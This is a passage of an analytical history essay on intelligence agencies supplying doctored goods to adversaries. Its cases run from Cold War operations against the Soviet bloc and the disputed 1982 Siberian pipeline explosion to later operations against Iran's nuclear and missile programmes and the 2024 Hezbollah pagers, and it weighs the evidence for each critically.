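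Eventually, according to Pastor, Bulgarian intelligence intercepted a shipment of sabotaged parts, and the Soviets demanded that the Austrian come to Sofia and explain. Since the Bulgarians were the customers, "intercepted" may mean that their security officers were inspecting what their own buyers brought in. Smith and his colleagues thought the summons was a trap and closed the operation down.

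The Austrian survived, and NDTV reports that he moved back to Europe after the Cold War and made a fortune in real estate. Bill Kinane, who helped supervise the case, thought the Austrian had done it "for the sheer fun of doing it" and because he hated the Russians.

If Intering was part of Weiss's programme, this ending contradicts his claim that it was "never detected". But the discovery did not deter Bulgaria from buying smuggled American computers, as the 1988 case shows. The Bulgarians seem to have dropped one dealer and kept buying from others.

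### The crates of sand

Several people have described American officials replacing a Soviet bloc order with sand, but their details differ. Weiss credits the Commerce Department with discovering Line X's order for the embargoed computer. He gives no date, but tells the story among events of the early 1970s, just before discussing the Apollo-Soyuz mission of 1975.

In Dorfman's version, the FBI intercepted the order as part of Intering. The order was for $400,000 worth of computer hardware from Proquip, a San Jose company, and the FBI sent 6,000 pounds of sandbags instead. In the third case, Customs agents emptied Dietmar Ulrichshofer's crate of semiconductor equipment before it reached Vienna in June 1981.

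The Vienna case has the strongest evidence, including a date, a named dealer and a criminal prosecution, and it shows that American officials did this at least once. Dorfman's shipment could be the same one, but this is a guess. Both left California in the early 1980s, and a journalist might call semiconductor equipment "computer hardware". Weiss's case seems to be earlier, unless he misdated it when writing two decades later.

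The disagreement about which agency was responsible matters less than it seems, because the Commerce Department, Customs and the FBI might all have worked on the same case. Commerce handled export licences, Customs could seize goods at the port, and the FBI followed the spies. Officials at each agency might later have remembered the case as their own. The Los Angeles Times' *The Untouchables* notes that Customs and the Commerce Department both stepped up enforcement of export controls in 1981, so by then more officials could claim credit.

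Sending sand also doesn't fit well with Intering, because a buyer who receives a crate of sandbags learns that the authorities know about the order and will wonder whether his dealer told them. The Austrian could have said that Customs had caught him, as it did real smugglers, but he could hardly have used that excuse often. Or the Proquip order may have gone through a different dealer, whom the FBI was willing to ruin.

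### Running a seller or tampering with someone else's shipment

An agency can get into an illicit acquisition channel in two ways. It can run a seller, as with the Austrian, or gain access to goods that a real smuggler is already sending, as with the sand.

An agency that runs its own seller has a great deal of control. It decides what to offer and which units to alter, and can take as long as it needs to prepare them. After a bad delivery, it can send working goods and have the seller apologise and blame the courier. It also hears what the customer thinks of the goods. The CIA later used the Tinner family in this way against Iran and Libya, and front companies sold Hezbollah its pagers. Owning the manufacturer gives an agency still more control. Dorfman mentions Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines that sold flawed equipment for years while the United States secretly ran it.

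The disadvantage is that many people have to know about the operation. In Intering, those who knew included the Austrian and his handlers, probably some staff at the companies that supplied the goods, and the people in London and Switzerland who, according to Crichton, helped with the logistics. Somebody also had to keep Customs from arresting the FBI's smuggler, which was a real danger after 1981. The seller is the weakest point, because he has to meet the buyers in person and they can summon him to Sofia.

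An agency that tampers with someone else's shipment can keep the secret among far fewer people, perhaps only a handful of customs officers and technicians. The smuggler does not need to know about the tampering, so he can sincerely vouch for the goods to customers who already trust him.

An agency that intercepts a shipment has to work with whatever the customer ordered, and it must open, alter and repack the goods before anyone notices a delay. Filling a crate with sand takes little skill, but a subtle change to an unfamiliar machine would probably require advance notice of the order and a second machine to practise on. The agency also has to reach the goods in time. *Werner Bruchhausen (born 1939)*, an online collection of records about a private smuggling network, includes testimony about American electronics that passed through West Germany "in-transit" to Switzerland and then to the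 Soviet Union. The traders believed that this broke no German law, because the goods never formally entered the country. Once such a shipment had left the United States, an American agency would have needed a foreign government's help or a secret operation on foreign soil to reach it.

After delivery, the agency has no one to reassure the buyer, and it may never learn whether the flaw worked. But it also has no agent to rescue if the buyer finds the tampering. The buyer will probably suspect the dealer first, and may not believe a professional smuggler's denial even if it is true.

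## Did sabotaged software blow up a Siberian pipeline?

The best-known claim about the CIA's programme, that it used doctored software to blow up a Soviet gas pipeline in 1982, is probably false. The public story began with one retired official, Thomas Reed, who later said he did not know whether it was true, and the pipeline he described was not yet carrying gas. If the claim were true, it would be by far the strongest evidence that doctored goods can do serious damage.

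### What Reed claimed

Reed, a former secretary of the Air Force, served on Reagan's National Security Council staff from January 1982 to June 1983. He told the story in his memoir *At the Abyss*, published in March 2004. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was preparing to build a pipeline from the Urengoy gas field in Siberia to Western Europe, and it wanted computers to control the valves, compressors and storage. The National Security Archive, a Washington group that seeks the release of government files, quotes the main passage in a 2013 blog post, *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion*. In that passage, Reed says that the Soviets asked the United States for the software and were refused, so the KGB sent someone to steal it from a Canadian company. He says that American intelligence, forewarned by Vetrov's documents, altered the software with Canadian help before it reached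 the KGB.

Reed wrote that the software was "programmed to go haywire" after a period of normal running, resetting pumps and valves until the pressure was far higher than the joints and welds could bear. According to Reed, this caused the "most monumental non-nuclear explosion and fire" ever seen from space. He said that the explosion hurt nobody but significantly damaged the Soviet economy. He told the Washington Post, whose report The Moscow Times reprinted, that it happened in the summer of 1982.

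Reed gave Wired more detail in March 2004. The Skeptics question-and-answer thread *Did the CIA blow up a Siberian pipeline in 1982* (dont_shog_me_bro, 2019) reproduces the interview, along with extracts from much of the serious writing on the claim. Reed said the software ran properly for four or five months and then started a "pressure test". He said the Americans had expected leaks "all the way from Siberia to Germany", but the welds blew apart. According to Reed, the Air Force thought the blast was equivalent to three kilotons of TNT, about a fifth of the Hiroshima bomb's yield.

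Reed also described the alarm in Washington. In his account, American infrared satellites picked up the event, and NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, feared a missile launch or a small nuclear explosion. Gus Weiss then "came down the hall" and told his colleagues not to worry, but Reed says he did not explain why until about twenty years later.

### How the story spread

William Safire told the story first, in his New York Times column of 2 February 2004, a month before Reed's book appeared. In the version the Taipei Times carried, he dated the blast to June 1982 and called the hidden code a "Trojan Horse", a program that looks useful but secretly does something else. A blog post from the same day, Princeton CITP's *Safire*, warned that nothing yet corroborated the story and that it had appeared on an opinion page.

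The Washington Post's report followed on 27 February, and other newspapers picked it up, including The Vindicator, an Ohio daily, which ran it under the headline *REAGAN ERA Book reveals sabotage by CIA*. The Post relied on Reed's book, Weiss's 1996 article for a CIA journal and an interview with Reed. Its report brought the story to many more readers but included no new witness to the explosion.

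Even people who condemned the operation believed the story. Matt Bivens, a former editor of The Moscow Times, did not question whether the blast had happened when he called the operation "criminal stupidity" and wrote that it met the definition of an act of war. He also worried that the Soviets might have mistaken the blast for a nuclear attack.

Writers on computer security then took up the story. Schneier (2005), in *Cold War Software Bugs*, repeated it without apparent doubt, as did Tim Weiner in *Legacy of Ashes*, his 2007 history of the CIA. Others, who had few other cases in which code might have wrecked machinery, called the alleged sabotage the first attack of the cyberwar age. Schneier was much more careful in March 2020, when he wrote in *Story of Gus Weiss* that Weiss's campaign "may or may not" have caused an explosion, if there had been one at all (Schneier, 2020).

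The details also changed in retelling. The National Security Archive moved the explosion to "around Halloween 1982". A column in Townhall (2022) still told the story as fact but set it on the Druzhba pipeline, which carries oil and had been running since the 1960s.

### What supports it, and how much of that comes from Weiss

The only support in print before 2004 is a brief mention of flawed pipeline turbines in Weiss's article. Turbines drive the compressors that push gas along a pipeline, so a flawed one could shut down a compressor station and reduce the flow. But a turbine is not control software, and Weiss does not say that anything exploded.

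That omission is hard to explain if the explosion was real. Weiss was proud of the programme and mentioned that defective plans had disrupted a tractor factory, so he would hardly have left out the largest non-nuclear explosion ever seen from space unless someone made him. The CIA might have made him omit it in 1996 and relaxed by 2004, when Reed says it cleared his book. But the simpler explanation is that Weiss had no explosion to report.

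The CIA's clearance of the book does not show that the explosion happened either, because reviewers check manuscripts for secrets, not accuracy. An untrue story might even be easier to clear, since it reveals no secrets.

Two other pieces of evidence might be independent of Weiss. The recollection of Roger Robinson, who handled international economics on the National Security Council staff, supports the story, and Weiner had three sources for his account. Those three sources would be strong evidence if each had learned of the explosion separately, for example from satellite images or from running the operation, but much weaker if they had heard about it from Weiss or from one another. Robinson in particular may have heard about it from Weiss, who worked on international economics for the same staff.

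Everything else leads back to Weiss. Safire relied on Reed, and had known Weiss since the Nixon years. Reed told Alex French, for a March 2020 article in Wired, that Weiss was his only source. Weiss never publicly confirmed the story, and he died in November 2003, about ten weeks before Safire's column appeared.

Reed's one firsthand memory was of the alarm. He was in the building when something in the Soviet Union puzzled American intelligence and Weiss told people not to worry. I see no reason to doubt this, but it does not show that Weiss knew of any sabotage. Weiss followed Soviet technology and energy for a living, so if he had learned that the hot spot lay on a pipeline route, he could have told his colleagues it was a gas fire and not a missile.

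### Reed's later doubts

In 2004 Reed defended the story, telling Wired that several of Reagan's former top officials had vouched for Weiss. But Reed did not say that any of them had confirmed the explosion.

By October 2010 Reed was much less sure. When the journalist Kim Zetter asked whether he believed Weiss's account, he answered, "I don't really know if it happened", as she reported in *Countdown to Zero Day* (2014). He still remembered "a great event that puzzled the intelligence community", but could not say whether it had been a pipeline explosion. He acknowledged that there might have been an explosion that wasn't caused by a Trojan horse, and that both his and Weiss's memories might have changed over the years.

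In 2020 he told French that he had joined two stories together himself, presumably the alarm he remembered and what Weiss had told him about doctored pipeline equipment. This contradicts his earlier claim that Weiss had explained the alarm to him. If the later version is right, Weiss may never have said that the CIA blew up a pipeline.

### The accident near Tobolsk

Within weeks of the book's release, Vasily Pchelintsev, who headed the KGB office in Siberia's Tyumen region in 1982, told The Moscow Times that Reed's account was "rubbish". He thought Reed must mean an accident in April 1982, about 50 kilometres from the city of Tobolsk.

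According to Pchelintsev, a government commission blamed two construction faults. The builders had not put a bend in the pipe to let it expand and contract with the temperature, and had not weighted it down in the marsh. On a warm April day the pipe rose out of the thawing ground and expanded. When the cold returned at night, it shrank and snapped, and a spark lit the gas. The flames shot sideways and set fire to a second pipeline 12 metres away.

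The fire was huge, and passing pilots reported it to the airport at Tyumen, but nobody was hurt. The two lines supplied the industrial city of Chelyabinsk, not Western Europe. Pchelintsev said Chelyabinsk went without gas for a day while workers rebuilt the damaged sections. He also said he knew of no other gas explosion in the region that year.

This fits much of what Reed remembered. The fire was large, broke out in empty country during his time at the White House, and caused no casualties, and the Soviet authorities kept it quiet. The date is a few months too early for Reed's "summer", a small error for someone recalling events two decades later.

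Reed replied that "the KGB is hardly a repository of factual reporting" and that people should disregard the findings of any Soviet commission. His distrust had some basis, since Soviet officials routinely hid accidents and kept this one secret for 22 years. Pchelintsev may also have played it down, since rebuilding two large pipelines in a thawing marsh in one day would have been remarkably quick. But he was admitting to an accident that his government had concealed and blaming it on Soviet builders, which seems an unlikely way to protect his country's reputation.

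A Ukrainian specialist offers him some support. A 2011 article by Zakhmatov, Glushkova and Kryagich, published in Kiev, includes the recollections of an engineer who spent about 250 days a year from 1980 to 1982 repairing pipelines between Ufa and Tyumen. He said his team had helped deal with all the major accidents of those years, most of which were caused by unsafe work and badly laid pipe in marshland. He had never heard of Reed's explosion.

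Skeptics have sometimes been careless with Pchelintsev's evidence. The historian David Painter, who looked for independent confirmation of Reed's story and found none, says the Moscow Times blamed operator error, when it blamed construction. A book review in Inside Story calls Pchelintsev the former head of the KGB, though he was a regional chief.

In another explanation, published on a website in 2019, an engineer noticed a leak and raised the pressure to keep the gas flowing, and a passing train ignited the cloud. This is probably a mix-up with a disaster it closely resembles, near Ufa in June 1989, when gas from a leaking pipeline exploded as two passenger trains went by and killed more than 500 people. A reader commenting on Schneier's 2020 post also suggested a blast on that railway, though he dated it to 1987 or 1988. The Ufa disaster cannot be the event Reed remembered, because he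 had left the White House staff six years before it happened.

### Would the Soviets have complained?

Safire thought the KGB kept quiet because it was embarrassed to have stolen bogus technology. But Lieutenant General Nikolai Brusnitsin, deputy chairman of the Soviet State Technical Commission, complained publicly about doctored computers in a short book published in English as *Openness and Espionage*. The political scientist Thomas Rid describes its contents in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, a 2012 article that he expanded into a book.

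Brusnitsin listed tracking devices hidden in packages, extra electronic units that collected and passed on data, and "gimmicks" that destroyed a computer's software and memory. His most dramatic example was a virus in a computer that a West German firm had sold to a Soviet shoe factory. As an official trying to show that the West sabotaged its exports, he would surely have cited a pipeline explosion instead if he had known of one.

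He might not have known, because the Soviets could have blamed the explosion on bad welding and never looked at the software. But Reed wrote that they eventually realised they had been stealing bogus technology, and if so, they would have looked at the pipeline first.

Rid also points out that newspapers reported other Soviet pipeline accidents in the early 1980s but not this one. He judged the evidence too "thin and questionable" to prove that anyone had successfully used a logic bomb, which is hidden code that does damage at a set time or when some condition is met. His verdict leaves open the possibility that something of the kind happened, but the timing and the physics make it less likely.

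### Was there enough time?

Weiss proposed his plan to William Casey in January 1982. If the software ran for four or five months before it failed, as Reed said, a blast in June would mean Soviet engineers had installed it in January or February. If the blast came at the end of August, they could have installed it as late as March or April.

In those few weeks Casey had to get Reagan's approval, and the CIA had to find out which software the KGB was after and bring in the Canadians. Programmers had to alter the software so that it would pass inspection. The KGB then had to steal it, get it to the Soviet Union and have it tested. Mikhail Leontyev, another KGB veteran, told The Moscow Times that the Soviets checked their secret purchases thoroughly. Finally, engineers had to fit it to a working pipeline, which can take months even with the supplier's help.

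Weiss presents his January meeting with Casey as the origin of the programme. The CIA had Vetrov's documents from August 1981 and could have started earlier, but that would have required a separate operation, which Weiss does not mention. The National Security Archive's Halloween date would have given the CIA several more months, but Reed put the explosion in summer.

A worse problem is that the pipeline did not yet exist. According to *The CIA Says it Blew up a Russian Gas Pipeline in 1982*, a polemical but well-footnoted blog post, construction of the export line began in mid-1982, workers finished laying the pipe in July 1983, and the first gas reached Western Europe in January 1984. In June 1982 the Reagan administration was still trying to stop construction by extending its sanctions to European suppliers.

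If the flawed turbines Weiss described were meant for the export line, they would have gone in well after the supposed explosion, because work on installing the line's 40 compressors started only after the pipe was in place. He may have meant another pipeline, or a later and less spectacular failure.

A defender of the story could argue that the explosion happened on one of the older lines that already carried Siberian gas, such as those to Chelyabinsk, but this would contradict much of the rest of the account. Safire called the target "the new trans-Siberian gas pipeline". Reed told Wired that the planners had expected leaks as far as Germany, and he gave disrupting Soviet export earnings as one of the aims.

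### Was there any software to sabotage?

The same blog post cites a September 1982 CIA report that the French company Thomson-CSF had won the contract for the export line's computerised controls. Jacques Prévost, who had put Vetrov in touch with French intelligence, worked for Thomson-CSF. According to the company, the system was not finished until 1991. The KGB might still have wanted Canadian software for another pipeline, or as insurance in case American pressure stopped the French from delivering. But the export line could hardly have been running on that software in early 1982.

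A former executive of Cov-Can, a company connected with the Canadian part of the story, says the software came from another firm in 1986. If so, it arrived about four years too late to have caused the alleged explosion.

The blog post also argues that Canada would not have helped, because Pierre Trudeau's government opposed the American sanctions on the pipeline. This is less persuasive, since François Mitterrand opposed the sanctions just as firmly while his intelligence service was giving the CIA Vetrov's documents.

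Soviet gas pipelines of the time probably had little computerized equipment for a Trojan horse to control. The Ukrainian engineer said operators ran them mainly by hand and computers came in only at the end of the 1990s. The Thomson-CSF system suggests a somewhat earlier date, but still long after 1982. One commenter in the Skeptics thread objects that programmable controllers were routine at the time for pumps and valves even in small American sewage works, but this doesn't show that Soviet pipelines used them.

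Even with full control of the compressors, the software would still have had to overcome the relief valves, which open when the pressure rises too high. According to the engineer, they work independently of the main control system. Pipelines are also built to withstand more than their normal pressure. A compressor ordered to run too fast might well damage itself or trigger a shutdown before it burst a sound pipe. A badly welded pipe could fail sooner, but it might have failed without any sabotage, as the one near Tobolsk did.

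### How big is three kilotons?

A kiloton of TNT is about 4.2 terajoules, so three kilotons is about 12.6 terajoules. Burning a cubic metre of natural gas at ordinary pressure releases roughly 37 megajoules, so releasing the same energy takes about 340,000 cubic metres.

That is not much gas for a big pipeline. The largest Soviet lines were about 1.4 metres across and ran at about 75 atmospheres. One kilometre of such pipe has a volume of about 1,540 cubic metres and, at that pressure, holds gas that would fill around 115,000 cubic metres at ordinary pressure, so three kilometres would contain enough. At the export line's full capacity of 32 billion cubic metres a year, the same amount would pass through in under six minutes.

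So a pipeline accident could easily release three kilotons' worth of heat. Releasing it in a single blast is much harder, because the gas inside a pipe has no oxygen to burn with. When a pipe breaks, the gas escapes over minutes or hours and, if ignited, burns as it mixes with the air. Burning 340,000 cubic metres over an hour would release heat at an average of about 3.5 gigawatts. That is an enormous fire, but it would not flatten a forest or produce a shock wave like a bomb's.

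A bursting pipe does cause a blast of its own, because the gas is under pressure. But the pressure stores energy equal to only several tons of TNT per kilometre of pipe, and most of the gas is too far from the break to escape at once.

To produce a three-kiloton explosion, the gas would have to mix with air without catching fire. Methane, the main component of natural gas, burns in air only at concentrations between about 5 and 15 percent. Mixed with air in the ideal proportion, 340,000 cubic metres of gas would fill a dome roughly 240 metres across. But a gas cloud burning in the open usually puts only a small part of its energy into a blast wave. If that share were between 3 and 10 percent, the explosion would need the contents of some 30 to 100 kilometres of pipe, all mixed with air before igniting. Methane is also lighter than air and tends to rise and disperse, which makes such an explosion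 even less likely.

The engineer in Kiev said that a three-kiloton gas explosion in the open is impossible. He pointed out that large gas explosions generally need buildings or industrial plant to trap the cloud, as at Flixborough, an English chemical works that blew up in 1974. "Impossible" may be too strong, since the Ufa disaster was a very large explosion in open country. But the Ufa pipeline carried liquefied petroleum gas, whose vapour is heavier than air and had collected in low ground beside the railway.

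A real blast of that size would also have left obvious damage. The blog post compares it with the 1917 explosion of a munitions ship at Halifax, Canada, which was also about three kilotons. That explosion damaged 12,000 buildings and, by the post's count, killed some 1,500 people. A location in an empty part of Siberia would explain the lack of deaths, but people far away would have heard the blast, and the seismometers that Western governments used to watch for Soviet nuclear tests might have recorded it. None of the accounts mentions a seismic record.

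The figure of three kilotons may have started as an estimate of the heat detected by infrared satellites. An analyst who converted the heat from a big gas fire into kilotons could easily have arrived at three, and someone who later heard the figure without the explanation would naturally have imagined a bomb. This is a guess, but if it is right, Reed's account of the satellites and Pchelintsev's account of the fire could both be true.

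### What the files might show

Reed said that nobody wrote memoranda of the discussions about how to use Vetrov's material. That is believable for an operation this secret, so the absence of a written plan proves little. When the National Security Archive published its post, it had found no government documents on the explosion and had requested some under the Freedom of Information Act.

NORAD has found no record of the alarm, and secrecy about the sabotage does not explain why. Satellite operators and duty officers who knew nothing of the CIA's plan would have routinely logged a possible missile launch or nuclear explosion in the Soviet Union, though some logs may be lost or still classified.

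Weiss's papers are the most promising place to look for evidence. The Reagan Library's *Weiss, Gus*, a guide to his White House files from 1981 to 1983, warns that even folders marked open may be missing documents, most often ones that contain classified national security material. Researchers can ask for the closed files to be reviewed. A note from the summer of 1982 about a fire in Siberia would help to settle what Weiss knew at the time.

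## Later operations against Iran, Libya and Hezbollah

The evidence for doctored goods is better for cases after the Cold War. International inspectors examined some of the items, American prosecutors described others in court, and Iranian and Israeli officials eventually discussed a few in public. The main target was Iran's uranium enrichment programme, which spins uranium gas at high speed in centrifuges to concentrate the isotope that fuels reactors and, at higher concentrations, bombs. Sanctions stopped Iran from buying much of the equipment openly, so it used front companies and middlemen, as the Soviet Union had.

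### Vacuum pumps from American laboratories

Iran and Libya both bought centrifuge technology from Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer who helped build Pakistan's bomb and then ran a black market in nuclear equipment. Three Swiss engineers, Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco, worked for Khan's network. The CIA recruited Urs in 2000 and the other two later, and paid the family as much as $10 million over four years, according to *In Nuclear Net's Undoing, a Web of Shadowy Deals* (Broad and Sanger, 2009).

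In 2003 and 2004, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, found identical vacuum pumps in Iran and Libya. Centrifuges must spin in a vacuum, so an enrichment plant depends on its pumps. The pumps they found looked sound but did not work properly. The inspectors traced them from their German maker, Pfeiffer Vacuum, to the Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. A European official told Broad and Sanger that nuclear experts there had made sure the pumps "wouldn't work".

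It is less clear how the pumps got from New Mexico to the Middle East. *Eli Lake's New Report and the Inadvertent Conflation of Sources*, published by David Albright's Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, cites a 2005 report in the German magazine Focus that seven pumps sold to American national laboratories in 2000 ended up in Iran and Libya. One reached Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, through a trading company in Dubai.

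Albright does not know whether the Tinners handled the pumps. His institute says that people have often exaggerated the family's role, frequently with encouragement from the Tinners, who hoped to avoid prosecution in Switzerland. *Operation Sabotage*, by the journalist Eli Lake, credited Albright with the story that the Tinners sold the pumps, and Lake's magazine had to print a correction. If Albright's doubts are justified, the Tinners may have been valuable informants without selling the doctored pumps.

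The purpose of the alterations is uncertain. Albright told Lake that the laboratories modified the pumps either to bug them or to make them break down. NPR's *Inside The United States' Secret Sabotage Of Iran* pointed out that a bugged pump could have shown where Iran's secret plants were. The inspectors' finding that the pumps failed makes sabotage more likely, though a badly fitted bug could also break a pump.

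No public source documents any damage from the pumps. Albright said that breaking the vacuum in a linked group of centrifuges could destroy hundreds of machines, but only one of the seven pumps is known to have reached Natanz. The operation was also hard to deny, because Pfeiffer presumably had records of who bought each pump, and the inspectors could visit the buyer's plant and then ask the manufacturer. The Soviet Union never let outsiders look at its illicit purchases in this way.

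The Tinners clearly helped as informants. Gary Samore, who had run the National Security Council's nonproliferation office, told Broad and Sanger that they provided the first indications that Iran had acquired centrifuges. They were also a source for the seizure of centrifuge parts bound for Libya in 2003. The CIA wanted to keep its methods and informants out of a Swiss trial. Washington urged Switzerland to destroy the family's files, and the Swiss government decided to do so in November 2007. Albright's institute thinks the intervention backfired, because the resulting row revealed far more about the operation and alerted Iran to the sabotaged equipment.

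### The power supplies at Natanz

MacVicar, Velie and Guttman reported for CBS News, in *U.S. Working To Sabotage Iran Nuke Program*, that power supplies at the pilot enrichment plant at Natanz blew up in April 2006 and destroyed 50 centrifuges. Broad and Sanger describe a single power supply from Turkey, where Khan's network did business with two makers of industrial control equipment. Gholamreza Aghazadeh, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that someone had "manipulated" the equipment. Iran then checked all its imported instruments.

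This is the best-attested damage from doctored goods in Iran's nuclear programme before 2020, but the evidence is thin. It consists of Aghazadeh's statement and the word of officials who would not let CBS name them or their country. Aghazadeh had reason to blame sabotage rather than bad engineering. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former State Department official, told MacVicar and colleagues that Iran might blame foreign spies for failures that its own haste had caused.

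If it was sabotage, the power supply was a good part to choose. It is a much more ordinary purchase than a centrifuge, so Iran had less reason to study it closely, yet its failure wrecked 50 centrifuges that were hard to obtain. Iran recovered, and by 2010 it had installed about 8,500 centrifuges, according to an analyst Lake interviewed. The 50 wrecked machines equal about 0.6 percent of that total.

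Iran's centrifuges continued to perform badly, and outsiders could not tell why. Lake reports that monthly output of low-enriched uranium at Natanz fell from 90 kilograms in autumn 2008 to 70 by the end of the year, from the same machines. Ivan Oelrich, a nuclear scientist, estimated that the centrifuges ran at 20 percent efficiency and could not rule out sabotage as one cause. Michael Adler, who studied Iran's programme at a Washington research centre, thought inexperienced staff or poor design could explain the trouble. Both spoke before researchers had linked Natanz to the computer worm Stuxnet. According to NPR, the worm made centrifuges spin too fast and destroyed nearly a thousand.

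### Operation Merlin

In Operation Merlin, the CIA supplied a false design rather than a faulty machine. In 1996, its counter-proliferation staff thought of having an American laboratory design a firing set, a key part of a nuclear bomb, with flaws that would keep it from ever working. Consortium News' *CIA Found No Magic in Operation Merlin* (2015), a critical account based on CIA cables, says the aim was to make Iran waste time, money and people on it.

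The CIA recruited a Russian émigré, code-named Merlin, to deliver the plans. He had been an engineer at Arzamas-16, a Soviet nuclear weapons centre, so he could plausibly pose as someone with secrets to sell. In early 2000 he took the plans to Vienna, where he had trouble finding the Iranians' address, according to AP's *CIA asset 'Merlin' testifies about mission at CIA leak trial*.

When CIA officers first showed Merlin the plans, he said, "This won't work", one of them testified, as Courthouse News reported. He had noticed missing components, which the designers had left out on purpose. A second Russian engineer also had questions about the plans, according to emptywheel's *Merlin*, a blog post on the CIA cables. If Merlin saw the gaps so quickly, an Iranian specialist might have too. The CIA would presumably argue that the gaps were believable, because the Soviet system let each engineer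 see only part of a design.

The journalist James Risen revealed the operation in his 2006 book *State of War*. He suggested that it was reckless and might even have helped Iran's nuclear programme, claims the CIA strongly disputed, according to The Yeshiva World's *Imprisoned Ex-CIA Officer Loses Appeal Of Leak Conviction*. The critics' best evidence comes from the CIA's own preparations. An American "red team" of specialists, who tested the plans as an opponent might, was able to use them within five months, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Leak Trial of CIA Whistleblower Jeffrey Sterling*.

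That test is worrying but not conclusive. American weapons specialists would probably have needed less time than Iranian ones, and a working firing set is only one part of a bomb. But the CIA had spent three and a half years preparing the offer, and if good engineers could get something useful from the plans in five months, the plans were probably too close to a real design. The FBI had run the same risk when it passed altered chemical weapons research to the GRU.

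The courts did not need to resolve the dispute and never did. Jeffrey Sterling, a CIA officer who had worked with Merlin, stood trial for leaking the story to Risen, and a jury convicted him on nine counts in 2015. In *United States v. Sterling* (2017), the Fourth Circuit overturned one conviction because prosecutors had not proved that they brought the charge in the right place, but it upheld the rest. No public evidence shows that Iran built anything from the plans.

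The operation also made American intelligence about Iran harder to trust. An opinion article in Common Dreams (2015) predicted that the trial would lead the IAEA to re-examine American claims that Iran was seeking a bomb. Such a review would be reasonable, because a suspicious drawing found in Iran might now be one the CIA had planted.

### What Iran says it caught

The best-documented shipment of inferior goods to Iran failed to deceive its buyers. From 2008 to 2012, an Iranian businessman tried to buy a strong aluminium alloy from a firm in Illinois through front companies in Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. American agents swapped the tubes for ones of a weaker grade that would have torn apart at centrifuge speed, but the Iranians noticed before installing them. Derasat's *Unstated Factor in Iran Talks*, a republished New York Times report, describes the recorded call in which they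 complained to a business associate, who was an undercover American agent.

Criminal investigators handled the case, so it left court documents and recordings, which an intelligence agency would have tried to avoid. Failed operations may therefore be over-represented among the well-documented ones, and the tubes do not show that Iran usually caught such goods.

In September 2014, Iran exhibited equipment that it said foreign powers had sabotaged, including pressure sensors, industrial pumps and centrifuge parts. An official from Iran's atomic energy organisation told journalists this was only a small part of what it had found. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, had also said that someone tried to sabotage the cooling system of the unfinished reactor at Arak, which could have caused an "environmental catastrophe". American officials refused to say whether they were involved.

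Some of the exhibits may well have been genuine, since the IAEA had already found altered pumps in Iran. But Iran was negotiating with the United States at the time and gained from looking like a victim. There is no sign that outside experts tested the exhibits, so the display is weak evidence that any particular item was genuine. Iran's wider record of spy claims is another reason for doubt, and Lake notes that its state news service reported the arrest of a cell of spy squirrels in 2007.

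### Missile parts

The reported American campaign against Iran's missiles relied on the same weakness in supply, because sanctions had pushed Iran towards middlemen whom the CIA found fairly easy to penetrate. *U.S. Revives Secret Program to Sabotage Iranian Missiles and Rockets* (New York Times, 2019) cites more than half a dozen current and former officials. It describes an effort, begun under George W. Bush, to get faulty parts and materials to the suppliers of Iran's aerospace industry. The officials said that a small change to a single part could be enough to make a flight fail. The main aim was to ruin test launches so that Iran would hesitate to mass-produce a new missile.

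The CIA usually could not tell whether Iran had installed a sabotaged part. It found out once by chance, when a short-range Iranian missile landed in Baghdad's Green Zone and did not explode. Experts took the missile apart and found one of the sabotaged parts inside, according to a former senior official. If true, this shows that sabotaged parts reached finished weapons, but not that the part caused the missile to fail.

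The New York Times also pointed to Iran's satellite launches. Eight of the 12 since 2008 had failed, a failure rate of 67 percent, compared with about 5 percent worldwide. At a 5 percent failure rate, the chance of at least eight failures in 12 launches is roughly one in 60 million.

But the 5 percent failure rate comes largely from countries with long experience and good suppliers. By the newspaper's own figures, the worldwide failure rate in the 1950s, when everyone was a beginner, was 58 percent. A programme with that rate would lose at least eight of 12 launches about 38 percent of the time. Iran in 2008 could learn from decades of other people's work, so its failure rate without sabotage was probably lower than 58 percent, but it was also using an unreliable engine design and struggling to buy parts. Jonathan McDowell, a Harvard astronomer who tracks launches, thought the record was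 poor but not unusual for a country under sanctions.

Nobody knows the base failure rate, meaning the share of rockets that would have failed without tampering, so it is unclear how much the figures prove. The timing adds little evidence of sabotage. The sabotage programme had eased off before Mike Pompeo revived it in early 2017, and an Iranian rocket failed that July. Getting bad parts into a foreign programme can take years, so the revival probably came too late to explain that failure.

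The officials may also have had a reason to exaggerate. Diplomats told MacVicar and colleagues that making Iran believe someone had tampered with its components could delay it as effectively as actually doing so. A newspaper report about sabotage helps to create that belief, whether or not any given rocket carried a bad part. (The newspaper withheld some details, mostly the names of suppliers, because officials told it that the programme was continuing.)

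In August 2023, Iran said it had foiled an Israeli plot to sell it faulty missile components. A deputy defence minister said the plotters had tried to put an explosive circuit inside missiles to make them blow up at a set time, according to AFP's *Iran says foiled Israeli sabotage plot against missile sector* (2023). Reuters' *Iran Accuses Israel of Plot to Sabotage Missiles, State Media Report* (2023) adds that the alleged plot also targeted drones. Iran said it had watched the sellers from the start and arrested them, but it did not say how many there were or where they came from. Neither report includes an independent examination of the parts.

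Iran had at least one good reason to take such a threat seriously. In an interview reported in January 2025, Zarif said that the country's atomic energy organisation had bought a centrifuge platform in which Israel had hidden explosives. ABC News' *Israel supplied Iran with centrifuge platforms containing explosives, top official acknowledges* connects the remark with a blast at Natanz in April 2021. An Israeli television programme had already described explosives in the centrifuges' marble base, and a former head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, all but admitted responsibility on it. The two sides' accounts are unusually similar. Zarif blamed sanctions, which he said forced Iran to buy through several dealers instead of directly from a factory.

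### The Hezbollah pagers

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement backed by Iran, exploded in Lebanon and Syria. Hezbollah's walkie-talkies began exploding the next day. The Mossad had made both devices with explosives inside and sold them to the group through companies it secretly controlled.

The radios came before the pagers. In CBS News' *Israel's spy agency, Mossad, spent years orchestrating Hezbollah walkie-talkie, pager plots*, two former Mossad agents said that work on the radios began more than ten years before the attack and that Hezbollah eventually bought over 16,000 of them. The radios fitted into combat vests, which fighters wear only in battle, so in 2022 the Mossad started on a pager that members would carry all the time. ProPublica dates the pager plot to 2014, probably because of the earlier work on the radios,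 which that date fits better.

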